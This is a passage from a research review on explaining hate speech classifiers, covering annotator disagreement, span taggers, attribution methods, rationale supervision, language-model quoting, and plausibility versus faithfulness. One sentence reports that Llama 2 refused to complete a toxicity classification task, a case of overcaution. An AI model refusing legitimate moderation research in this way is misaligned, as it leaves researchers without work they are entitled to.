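The strongest practical objection to keeping disagreement comes from moderation, where a platform must make a single decision to keep or remove each post. Calabrese and colleagues accept that models of several viewpoints describe readers better, but argue that a platform should write a detailed policy and have annotators apply it. They concede that moderators will still sometimes disagree, such as about whether a phrase is a dehumanising comparison. *Explainability and Hate Speech* takes the same position and assumes that the policy determines the correct answer for each post.

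This is a good argument for one verdict per post, but one verdict doesn't require one set of marked words. In PLEAD, annotators applied a single policy to posts whose violation they already knew, and they still often marked different phrases that an expert accepted. Either phrase would explain the removal to a user. If researchers score a program against only one of these phrases, or against a majority vote that may contain neither, they will penalise some highlights that a moderator would find adequate. A platform could keep its single verdict and count a highlight as correct if it matches any mark that a reviewer has approved.

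*Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* suggests a different compromise, which is to build systems for particular communities instead of one that detects "average" abuse. A forum for programmers and a forum for gay teenagers could then each have its own standard, though somebody would still have to decide whose judgement sets it.

### Who did the marking

An annotator's background plausibly affects which words they mark as well as which label they choose. A member of the group in question may recognise a coded insult that others miss, or see that a slur is being used in a friendly way. Vidgen and colleagues recommend a varied pool of annotators for this reason. But most evidence on annotators' backgrounds concerns labels, and the studies behind these datasets offer little direct evidence about which words annotators mark.

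Muscato and colleagues came closest when they asked five people who differed in age, gender and nationality to rate a classifier's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts. For a post that openly insulted Muslims, four of the five gave the highlight 4 out of 5 for plausibility and the fifth gave it 3. For a sarcastic post about girls bringing sandwiches to the Boy Scouts, the ratings ran from 1 to 4. People can evidently disagree about whether a highlight makes sense, especially when the abuse is implicit. With only five raters, though, we can't tell whether the differences came from their backgrounds or their individual tastes. They also rated the classifier's highlights instead of marking words themselves.

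The annotators differ a great deal between datasets. Carton's were undergraduates, and ToxiSpanSE's were two software researchers, a woman and a man. The *X-MuTeST* team recruited people from several regions who were fluent in the languages concerned. In PLEAD, women produced 75% of the annotations, people who identify as straight produced 91%, and non-white people produced 75%. Any of these differences could contribute to the poor transfer between datasets, but their effects can't be separated from those of differences in posts and instructions.

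A direct test would have members and non-members of a targeted group mark the same posts, then compare overlap within each group with overlap between the groups. If background matters, two gay annotators should agree with each other more than with a straight annotator on posts about gay people. Training should be the same for everyone, since the discussions that raised agreement in *X-MuTeST* could also remove the differences the study is meant to measure.

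A varied pool of annotators may still have little influence on the gold spans if a majority vote decides them. If 91% of annotators identify as straight, as in PLEAD, and three are assigned to each post at random, about 25% of posts would have at least one annotator who doesn't identify as straight, but only about 2% would have two or more. A majority vote would therefore nearly always leave out a homophobic phrase that only these annotators noticed, while graded marks would record that someone had marked it.

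## How software produces highlighted spans

Software can produce a highlight in four ways. A tagging model learns from gold spans which words to mark. An attribution method takes a finished classifier and estimates how much each word contributed to its score. Rationale supervision uses people's marks to help train the classifier. A large language model can quote the offending words when asked. The comment "My gay neighbour is a complete idiot" can show how each method works, assuming that most annotators marked "complete idiot".

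### Tagging each word

A tagging model labels each word B for the beginning of a span, I for inside a span or O for outside.

| My | gay | neighbour | is | a | complete | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | O | B | I |

The software joins each B label to any I labels that follow it and highlights the resulting span. The separate label for beginnings keeps neighbouring spans apart.

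Most taggers build on BERT or a similar model. BERT turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and a small extra layer turns those numbers into probabilities for B, I and O. Training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the comment and $y_t$ the correct label for word $t$. If the tagger gives "complete" a probability of 0.60 of being B, that word adds 0.51 to the loss. If it gives "idiot" a probability of 0.95 of being I, that word adds only 0.05.

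A tagger that labels each word separately can produce impossible sequences, such as O for "complete" and I for "idiot", which would be a span without a beginning. Many taggers therefore add a conditional random field, which also scores each pair of neighbouring labels and picks the best sequence for the whole comment. Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) found in *MUTEX* that this layer added 1.3 points to the F1 of the Urdu tagger they built. Other models predict where a span starts and ends. In the SemEval competition, according to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, these models did slightly better on comments with one span, while taggers did clearly better on comments with several.

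A tagger has no connection to the classifier that flagged the comment. If classifier B from the earlier example had flagged it because of "gay", the tagger would still mark "complete idiot". Even a tagger that is very good at finding toxic words doesn't explain why the classifier flagged the comment.

### Measuring each word's effect on a classifier

Attribution methods need a classifier but no marked words. Suppose a classifier gives the comment a score of 0.90. Removing "gay" lowers the score to 0.80, removing "idiot" lowers it to 0.60, and removing both lowers it to 0.10. The other five words don't affect the score.

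The simplest method is to delete one word at a time and record how far the score falls. This gives 0.10 for "gay" and 0.30 for "idiot". These add up to 0.40, but together the words raised the score by 0.80. Either word alone keeps the score fairly high, so deleting them one at a time understates the effect of both.

LIME makes many copies of the comment with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula in which every word adds a fixed amount, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the formula gives "gay" 0.23 and "idiot" 0.43. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) limited LIME to 128 copies per post to save time. Because LIME removes words at random, a second run can give somewhat different scores.

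SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{t\}) - f(S)\bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the number of words, $f$ is the classifier's score, and $S$ ranges over every set of words that excludes word $t$. This is the same as adding the words in every possible order and averaging how much the score rises when $t$ is added. "Gay" raises the score by 0.50 if it is added before "idiot" and by 0.10 if it is added after, so it gets 0.30. "Idiot" raises the score by 0.70 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added second, so it gets 0.50. The two values now add up to 0.80, the full rise.

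The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly, from 128 for seven words to more than a billion for thirty, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample. Tchuente Mondjo (2026) objects in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* that LIME is unstable and SHAP is slow.

Gradient methods look inside the classifier, at how sharply its score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input and brings in the real words gradually:

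$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + s(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,ds,$$

where $x$ is the real input, $x'$ the blank one and $s$ the proportion of the way from one to the other. Qureshi and colleagues approximate the integral with 15 steps. In a simplified version of the example, each word fades in from 0 to 1. The effect of "gay" falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.10 at the end, because "idiot" is fading in as well, and the average is 0.30. A cheaper method, gradient times input, uses only the slope at the end and gives 0.10.

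Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the classifier calculates them anyway. BERT places a marker at the start of each text and uses it to classify the whole text. Attention controls how much information the marker takes from each word. Suppose the weights are 0.45 for "idiot", 0.20 for "complete", 0.15 for "gay" and 0.05 for each of the others. These weights don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. In this example, "complete" gets 0.20 even though removing it doesn't change the score.

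### Turning scores into highlights

All these methods give numbers, and someone still has to choose which words to colour. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 gives different highlights for the same classifier and comment:

| Method | "gay" | "idiot" | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.10 | 0.30 | "idiot" |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.30 | "idiot" |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.43 | "idiot" |
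| SHAP | 0.30 | 0.50 | "gay", "idiot" |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.50 | "gay", "idiot" |
| Attention | 0.15 | 0.45 | "idiot" |

A developer looking for bias would want to see "gay" highlighted here, but four of the six methods do not highlight it. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would fix this in most of them, but would also highlight "complete" under attention.

The usual alternative is to colour a fixed number or share of the words. This always produces a highlight, even on a comment with nothing toxic to mark, and the coloured words are often scattered. *ToxiTrace* instead colours everything between a sharp rise and a sharp fall in the scores. On Chinese posts, this raised character F1 to 55.2, from 43.0 when colouring the top 15% of tokens with the same classifier. Part of an attribution method's result can therefore come from the rule for turning scores into highlights.

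Developers also need some comments with marked words to choose a good rule for turning attribution scores into spans. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues produced toxic spans from attention, they trained their classifiers only on whole-post labels but tuned the threshold on separate development data. Attribution requires far fewer marked comments than tagging, but it may still require some.

### Training a classifier on the marked words

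Rationale supervision changes what the classifier learns. The usual form adds a penalty when its attention differs from people's marks:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attention}}.$$

The first term measures how wrong the predicted label is, the second measures how far the attention is from the marks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. After training, the software uses the attention weights as the highlight.

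In HateXplain's version, Mathew and colleagues use cross-entropy to compare the attention in BERT's last layer with the averaged marks. Cross-entropy grows when the classifier gives little attention to a word with a large share of the target. They can supervise any number of the layer's 12 attention heads, each of which calculates a separate set of weights. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 100.

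Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, introduced masked rationale prediction, which has no attention penalty. Before the model learns any labels, it receives posts with some of the annotators' marks and predicts the rest. For example, it might receive the mark on "idiot" and have to predict whether annotators also marked "complete". The researchers then train the same model to classify posts, hoping it will use what it learned about marked words.

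Supervised rational attention, the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, returns to the joint loss but supervises a single attention head in the middle of BERT. For each word, it squares the difference between the attention weight and the mark (1 or 0), then averages the squares. With the attention weights above, the penalty is

$$\frac{4(0.05)^2 + 0.15^2 + (0.20-1)^2 + (0.45-1)^2}{7} \approx 0.139.$$

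The attention penalty would fall to 0.071 if "complete" and "idiot" each had a weight of 0.5. It can't go lower here because attention adds up to 1 while the marks add up to 2. Eilertsen and colleagues multiply the penalty by 10, so the attention term is 1.39 with the current weights. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the label loss is only 0.22, so moving attention can reduce the total loss much more than improving the label prediction can.

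The table compares the three methods on HateXplain. Word F1 measures how well the highlighted words overlap with the words annotators marked. The stricter match score counts a highlight only if more than half of the words marked by either the method or the annotators were marked by both. "Idiot" would fail against "complete idiot" because the overlap is exactly half.

| | HateXplain's version | Masked rationale prediction | Supervised rational attention |
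|---|---|---|---|
| Marks used in training | Average of annotators | Majority | Majority |
| When the model learns from them | With the labels | Before the labels | With the labels |
| What the marks train | Attention in the last layer | Prediction of hidden marks | One head in a middle layer |
| Measure of error for the marks | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Squared difference |
| Label accuracy | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
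| Word F1 | 0.411 | 0.504 | 0.651 |
| Strict match | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.539 |

BERT trained without marks has an accuracy of 0.690, a word F1 of 0.497 and a strict match of 0.130. HateXplain's supervision therefore made BERT's highlights slightly less like people's. But it raised a simpler recurrent network's word F1 from 0.369 to 0.506.

The large lead of supervised rational attention probably overstates the improvement. Eilertsen and colleagues took the other results from earlier papers. When they set their own penalty to zero, which leaves BERT unsupervised as in the earlier work, word F1 was 0.122, compared with the 0.497 reported earlier. The two teams must have extracted highlights differently, perhaps because one head in a middle layer behaves differently from the last layer. On a measure that needs no threshold and checks only whether marked words rank above unmarked ones, supervised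 rational attention scored 0.753 and plain BERT 0.778.

Muscato and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Their figures for masked rationale prediction with majority marks are identical to those published earlier, including the strict match of 0.141. When they instead used every word that any annotator had marked, the strict match rose to 0.495. Such a small change to the marks is unlikely to have more than tripled the score. If they copied the older figure and measured only the new version themselves, most of the difference may come from how the scores were measured, and the two methods would perform fairly similarly.

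Better highlights don't always bring better labels. Eilertsen and colleagues show a hateful post that compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Supervision moved the classifier's attention onto the comparison, as intended, and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the classifier still labelled the post "offensive". In a friendly post with a reclaimed slur, the classifier gave the slur 99% of the attention and correctly labelled the post harmless. A moderator who saw only the highlight would probably assume the classifier had labelled that post harmful.

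Some newer methods supervise something other than BERT's usual attention. Tchuente Mondjo objects that attention can differ sharply between neighbouring words that belong together, such as "complete" and "idiot", and so calculates it with a bidirectional recurrent layer. Qureshi and colleagues tried four attribution methods in the penalty, one at a time. On HateXplain, word F1 was 0.60 with attention, 0.44 with integrated gradients, 0.38 with gradient times input and 0.22 with LIME, using the better highlighting rule for each. LIME doesn't use the classifier's internals, so the penalty may have been unable to correct the classifier's weights. Accuracy was between 0.78 and 0.80 with each method and 0.78 without a penalty.

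*X-MuTeST* trains on human marks for three rounds, then replaces them with the model's own word scores, calculated from runs of one, two and three words. As printed, the formula compares the classifier's output for the full text with its output for each run alone, and gives more importance to runs whose output differs more. This would favour harmless words. In the example, the full text scores 0.90, "idiot" alone scores 0.80 and "neighbour" alone scores 0.10, so "neighbour" would rank above "idiot". The formula would make sense if the researchers actually scored the text with each run removed, as in word deletion.

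### Asking a language model to quote

An operator can also give a large language model the comment and ask for the exact words that make the comment toxic. Software then searches the comment for those words and records their positions. No one has to mark training data, and the operator can adjust the request, for example by adding "include the group the comment attacks".

If the request is vague, the model might reasonably reply "idiot", "complete idiot" or the whole sentence. It may also correct the spelling, so that a search for the quoted text finds nothing, or quote a word that occurs twice without indicating which occurrence. Some models refuse to answer. *ToxiTrace* reports that Llama 2 would not complete its toxicity classification task, and attributes this to the model's strict safety training.

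*HateXScore* (2026) is a set of measures for written explanations of hate speech, including a check on their quotations. On openly hateful posts from HateXplain and HateCheck, nearly all the models gave a clear decision, but only some supported it with reasons that fitted the policy. GPT-4o did best and scored well on the quotation check.

A language model's quotation explains a separate classifier's flag no better than a tagger's highlight would. If the language model flagged the comment itself, the quotation at least comes from the model that made the decision, but it may still not reflect what produced that decision.

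### Results from 2021 and 2022

The SemEval competition tested the older methods on the same 2,000 news comments. The table gives character F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Winning entry, three BERT models that vote | 70.83 |
| One tagger based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT | 69.89 |
| Median of all teams | 67.58 |
| Word list from the training spans | 64.98 |
| SHAP on a BERT classifier | 59.87 |
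| LIME on a support vector machine | 59.21 |
| LIME on logistic regression | 58.88 |
| Attention in a recurrent network | 50.07 |
| Word deletion on a recurrent network | 38.29 |
| Marking nothing | 19.7 |

The winning entry combined two taggers with a model that predicts where spans start and end, and marked a character if at least two of the three did. It scored less than a point higher than one good tagger.

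The attribution results don't show which method is best, because teams applied the methods to different classifiers. SHAP applied to BERT, the stronger classifier, scored only one point higher than LIME applied to logistic regression. Logistic regression usually gives each word a fixed weight, so LIME's scores for it are close to a list of toxic words learned from whole-post labels. The best attribution result was therefore not much better than a learned word list could achieve.

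The following year, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested taggers on the full ToxicSpans dataset. SpanBERT scored 63.0 and ordinary BERT 59.7. SpanBERT learns language by predicting hidden runs of words, which may help it with phrases.

Researchers also extracted spans from the attention of two classifiers, and the weaker classifier gave better spans. A recurrent network with an AUC of 90.9 scored 57.7 for its spans, while BERT, with an AUC of 96.1, scored 49.1. BERT's attention was hardly useful, since marking nothing would score about 45.

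Training the recurrent network on 80,000 more comments raised both its AUC, to 94.2, and its span score, to 58.8, so worse classifiers don't necessarily give better explanations. The difference in span scores between the recurrent network and BERT more likely comes from how they use attention. By BERT's last layer, the numbers for each word contain information from the rest of the sentence. Attention to "is" could therefore carry information about "idiot", and a highlight based on it would mark the wrong word. The recurrent network also mixes in context, but it has far fewer layers.

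### Why a word list does so well

The word list that scored 64.98 contained words common inside the gold spans of the training comments and uncommon outside them. It marked those words wherever they occurred. It had higher precision than the winning entry. Adding related words from a thesaurus-like database lowered its score to 64.09.

The list has an advantage on ToxicSpans because most gold spans are single, common insults and the comments include few harmless uses of those words. It also gets a perfect score on any comment with no gold spans if it marks nothing there.

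The list does badly on the few phrases in the test. In the example, it would mark "idiot" but not "complete", finding 5 of 14 characters for an F1 of 0.53.

A system can therefore score 65 on this test without understanding context, and the best system scored only six points higher. Recognising a quotation or a friendly use of a slur hardly affects the score.

Taggers had a bigger lead over word lists in the 2022 results, where SpanBERT scored 63.0 and a word list 41.0, but much of that 22-point gap may come from the quality of the list. Like the broad list built from HateXplain, it included every word from the marked spans. A similarly crude list scored 41.6 in the 2021 competition. Nobody knows how the more selective list would have done on the 2022 release.

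### Language models since 2025

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) compared language models with a tagger on English posts combined from five datasets, including HateXplain and ToxicSpans. They had students mark the toxic words again. The results cover only toxic posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on the students' marks | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
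| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o marked too much text and the other models too little. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Claude's score to 0.56 and the larger Llama's to 0.54, but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.59. Giving the models a few worked examples helped some of them, but none scored as high as SpanBERT.

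SpanBERT had learned the students' marking habits from thousands of examples, an advantage that has little to do with understanding toxicity. For instance, the students marked the whole sentence in about a third of the toxic posts, and a language model given only an instruction has no examples showing when they did this. The students agreed with each other moderately (an alpha of 0.55), so GPT-4o may have scored five points lower partly because it marked different but defensible words.

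On the English tweets in *X-MuTeST*, GPT-4o achieved a word F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.39 for LIME, an ordinary attribution method, on either of two classifiers trained only on labels. Training those classifiers on human marks raised LIME's score to between 0.46 and 0.47. The best result, 0.51, came from combining the highlights of a classifier trained this way with words that Llama 3.1 chose.

*ToxiTrace* compared a wider range of methods on 2,533 Chinese posts, and language models scored far higher than standard attribution methods. Character F1 was 79.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.7 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but 49.9 for integrated gradients, 47.9 for LIME and 33.2 for attention. A tagger scored 53.1, though it was trained on spans written by a language model rather than by people. The researchers' own classifier reached 77.6 in about two minutes, while Qwen3-8B took almost 15 minutes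 and integrated gradients more than an hour. That classifier's result also depends on a language model, because Gemini helped write its training spans.

All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the tests don't show that taggers still have an advantage.

### Which scores are comparable

Arshad and colleagues put the best character F1 for English toxic spans at about 71, almost the same as the winning score in the 2021 competition. Atil's 0.70 for SpanBERT is not comparable with the model's 63.0 from 2022 or with the competition winner's score, because the three tests use different comments and gold spans. The two older tests also give full marks for correctly leaving a comment blank. Scores are comparable only within a row of this table, and a dash means the study did not report that method.

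| Test | Tagger | Attribution without marks in training | Rationale supervision | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2021, character F1 | 70.8 | 59.9 | – | – |
| ToxicSpans 2022, character F1 | 63.0 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Atil and colleagues, word F1 | 70 | – | – | 65 |
| *X-MuTeST*, English, word F1 | – | 41 | 48 | 46 |

The table has no row for HateXplain because researchers combine its annotators' marks by different rules. Eilertsen and colleagues report a word F1 of 0.651, Qureshi and colleagues report 0.60, and *X-MuTeST* reports 0.587, but Qureshi's gold spans follow the lenient rule and Eilertsen's don't. If one of three annotators had also marked "gay" in the example, a highlight on "complete idiot" would match the gold span exactly under Eilertsen's rule but miss a word under Qureshi's.

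## Whether a highlight shows what the classifier used

Character F1 and word F1 compare a highlight with the words that people marked. They measure plausibility (how convincing a highlight is to people) but not faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the classifier used). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that confusing the two is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the software reached it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. A moderator deciding whether to trust a flag has the same problem, with less at stake.

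### Measuring the two properties

Researchers who study hate speech highlights commonly use the measures that *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed for text classifiers in general. A classifier might give "Get lost, you pathetic clown" a score of 0.90 and highlight "pathetic clown", while annotators marked "you pathetic clown".

Two of the measures concern plausibility. Token F1 is the word F1 used earlier, which is 0.80 here. Overlap F1 is the stricter match score, which counts only highlights with an overlap above 0.5. The highlight here counts because two of the three marked words are shared, an overlap of 2/3.

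To measure faithfulness, researchers change the text and run the classifier again:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label on the full post, $x \setminus r$ is the post without the highlighted words, and $r$ is those words alone. If "Get lost, you" scores 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If "pathetic clown" alone scores 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Neither calculation needs human-marked words, so researchers can also test highlights on posts the classifier got wrong.

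### When a good match hides the reason

The earlier comment "My gay neighbour is a complete idiot" scored 0.90. It scored 0.80 without "gay", 0.60 without "idiot", and 0.10 with both removed. Annotators marked "complete idiot".

| Highlight | Token F1 | Overlap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complete idiot" | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "gay", "idiot" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0 |

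The first highlight matches the annotators perfectly and has good sufficiency, because "complete idiot" scores 0.80 by itself. Only its low comprehensiveness reveals the problem, because the comment still scores 0.60 with the insult removed. The second highlight accurately shows what a bad classifier used, though it looks odd, even offensive, because it presents "gay" as a reason for toxicity.

People can't judge a highlight's faithfulness by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject the idea that a highlight must be faithful if it helps users make better decisions. They imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the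 model works.

Muscato and colleagues asked their five raters to judge faithfulness by considering whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. Four of the five gave the highlight 5 out of 5 for the post that openly insulted Muslims. Those ratings reflect what the raters expected a classifier to use, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

In real tests, too, a method can do better on one property and worse on the other. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with LIME on seven datasets, none of them about hate speech. Attention was better at ranking human-marked words above the others on five datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven. On a fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 for words chosen at random.

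### The first scores for hate speech

Mathew and colleagues applied these measures to HateXplain. They used each classifier's five highest-scoring tokens as the highlight because annotators had marked about five on average.

| Classifier | Source of highlight | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
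| Recurrent network | LIME | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent network with rationale supervision | Attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent network with rationale supervision | LIME | 0.629 | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with rationale supervision | Attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
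| BERT with rationale supervision | LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Supervision made BERT's attention highlights less like people's and less faithful on both measures. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, and sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. Yet LIME's highlights for the same classifier became more comprehensive. Perhaps supervised BERT relied on a few words that LIME could find but the last layer's attention no longer highlighted.

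The recurrent network is a clearer case of plausibility improving without faithfulness. Its attention highlights came much closer to people's marks, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got slightly worse.

Mathew and colleagues also report that giving the attention penalty more weight improved plausibility and sufficiency. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where supervised BERT, which used the largest weight they tried (100), did worse on both measures than BERT without supervision. They chose the weight for classification performance, so a different one might have given better highlights.

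The table also lacks a baseline for deleting randomly chosen words, which DeYoung and colleagues included in their tests. Five tokens are more than a fifth of an average post, so deleting any five might lower the probability noticeably. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how good a comprehensiveness of 0.447 is.

### Training the highlight that people see

Supervised rational attention raised token F1 to 0.651, and Eilertsen and colleagues also describe its explanations as more faithful. Its sufficiency of −0.013 supports that claim, but its comprehensiveness of 0.417 does not, since it is below the 0.447 for plain BERT and the 0.479 for masked rationale prediction.

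The gap was much wider on the Portuguese dataset. Supervised rational attention scored 0.454 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP on the same base model trained without that supervision. Supervised attention still had the highest token F1 of the three.

Such highlights may not show what the classifier used. BERT has 144 attention heads, and this method trains only one of them on human marks and takes the highlight from that head. As Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100, token F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while classification performance stayed almost the same. The classifier may have switched to the words people mark and done equally well with them, or the displayed head may have changed while the other 143 changed little.

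One example is "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Before supervision, the head gave most weight to "you", "go" and "back". Afterwards, "hate" and "all" together received 84% of the attention. The new highlight matches the annotators' choices better, though the old one was arguably closer to the hostile part of the sentence. The example doesn't show whether the basis for the classifier's decision changed along with the highlight.

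A comprehensiveness of 0.417 suggests that the highlighted words matter to the classifier. But slurs and insults matter to almost any hate speech classifier, so a program that only marked them would probably score fairly well on this measure. A more direct test would be to disable the displayed head and see whether the predictions change.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, train the classifier to respond more strongly to the words people marked than to random words from the same post, then explain it with ordinary LIME or SHAP. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution had argued against pursuing plausibility, since an explainer built to convince people may give false justifications. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the classifier, not the explainer. That distinction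 is sound, but the gain was small. On HateXplain without the offensive posts, using a small version of BERT, their ranking measure for plausibility rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8.

### Two versions of sufficiency that disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require deciding which words count as highlighted. Muscato and colleagues also used versions that fade words instead of deleting them. In these versions, a word with an attention weight of 0.45 keeps 45% of the values that represent it when sufficiency is measured, and the other 55% when comprehensiveness is measured.

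| Method on HateXplain | Sufficiency, deleting | Sufficiency, fading | Comprehensiveness, deleting | Comprehensiveness, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain's version | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.421 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.479 | 0.652 |
| Masked prediction, graded marks and squared error | 0.293 | 0.092 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
| Supervised rational attention | −0.013 | 0.283 | 0.417 | 0.442 |

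Supervised rational attention scores better on sufficiency than masked rationale prediction when words are deleted, but worse when they are faded. The graded form of masked rationale prediction ranks last of the ten setups tested under deletion and first under fading. Across all ten, the correlation between the two versions of sufficiency is −0.46. Leaving out the graded form brings it close to zero, but two versions of the same measure should have a strong positive correlation.

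A likely cause is how widely each method spreads its attention. All four forms of masked prediction spread it over more words than the other six setups, and all four have better sufficiency under fading. When a method spreads attention widely, fading may leave a faint copy of the whole post, which the classifier can still use. Diffuse highlights would then score better whether or not they are faithful.

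Muscato and colleagues find that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are negatively correlated. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so the two measures tend to improve together, although the paper describes this as a trade-off.

The deletion scores for supervised rational attention may also have been copied, since they match those of Eilertsen and colleagues to the third decimal. Some of the gaps between methods may therefore come from differences in code.

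### What deletion does to a text

Deleting words can produce text unlike the training data. "Get lost, you" is a fragment, and a classifier trained on complete comments may score it strangely for reasons unrelated to the missing words. Deletion can also produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "No" is removed from "No immigrant deserves to die".

One remedy, called ROAR, is to delete the highlighted words throughout the dataset and retrain the classifier, so that texts with missing words resemble its training data. DeYoung and colleagues instead reused the existing classifier, which takes much less computation. Retraining also may produce a classifier that relies on different words from the one that needed explaining.

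Resck and colleagues' training improved sufficiency by 0.25 on HateXplain but worsened comprehensiveness by 0.03. Familiarity with fragments may explain part of this result, because they had trained the classifier on marked words without the rest of the post, and the sufficiency test uses the same kind of text.

Negative sufficiency is also ambiguous. It means the classifier is more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full post. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the context had been distracting it. That may be harmless when the post is openly hateful. But if a classifier wrongly flags "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting", the words "immigrants disgusting" alone might score higher than the whole sentence. The highlight would then have excellent sufficiency even though it leaves out the evidence against the label.

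The number of highlighted words also affects the scores. Suppose annotators mark only "complete idiot" in a longer comment. A highlight of the top five words has a precision of at most 0.40 and a token F1 of at most 0.57, and it fails the overlap test. A method that can stop after two words could score 1 on both precision and F1. The fixed cut-off therefore penalises methods that put nearly all their weight on one or two decisive words, because it forces them to highlight words to which they gave little weight.

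Eilertsen and colleagues report a token precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579. Given how many words annotators usually mark, their highlights probably contained three or four tokens, not five. Removing fewer words usually lowers the classifier's score less, so the comparison with plain BERT's comprehensiveness may be unfair to their method. DeYoung and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by averaging results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. But scores calculated that way, like those of Resck and colleagues, can't be compared with HateXplain's.

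Researchers can also look inside the classifier. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the words that experts had marked as biased in news sentences. They then restored the original values of a few attention heads and measured how much of the classifier's ability to tell biased from unbiased sentences returned. Of their eight classifiers, the one whose highlights best matched the experts' marks recovered almost nothing. When they trained its attention on the marks, its highlights matched slightly less well, but it recovered more.

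This is further evidence that plausibility doesn't track what happens inside a classifier, though it comes from only eight classifiers and a subject other than toxicity. Poor recovery may also mean that a classifier spreads its computation over many heads, which wouldn't make its highlights false.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights are an appealing explanation because the classifier computes them while producing its score, whereas LIME approximates the classifier from its inputs and outputs. In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as an explanation by looking for different weights that would leave a prediction nearly unchanged. If two very different highlights fit the same prediction, it is hard to say that either shows the reason for it.

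Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the attention weights for one text at a time proves little, since a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. As Jacovi and Goldberg recount, this also produced counter-examples, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some attention weights carry useful information about a model.

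As described earlier, BERT's later layers mix information between words, which is another reason to doubt that a highlight shows what the classifier used. DeYoung and colleagues also cite work showing that developers can easily train attention to mislead. Rationale supervision has a better purpose, but it also trains attention towards a chosen pattern.

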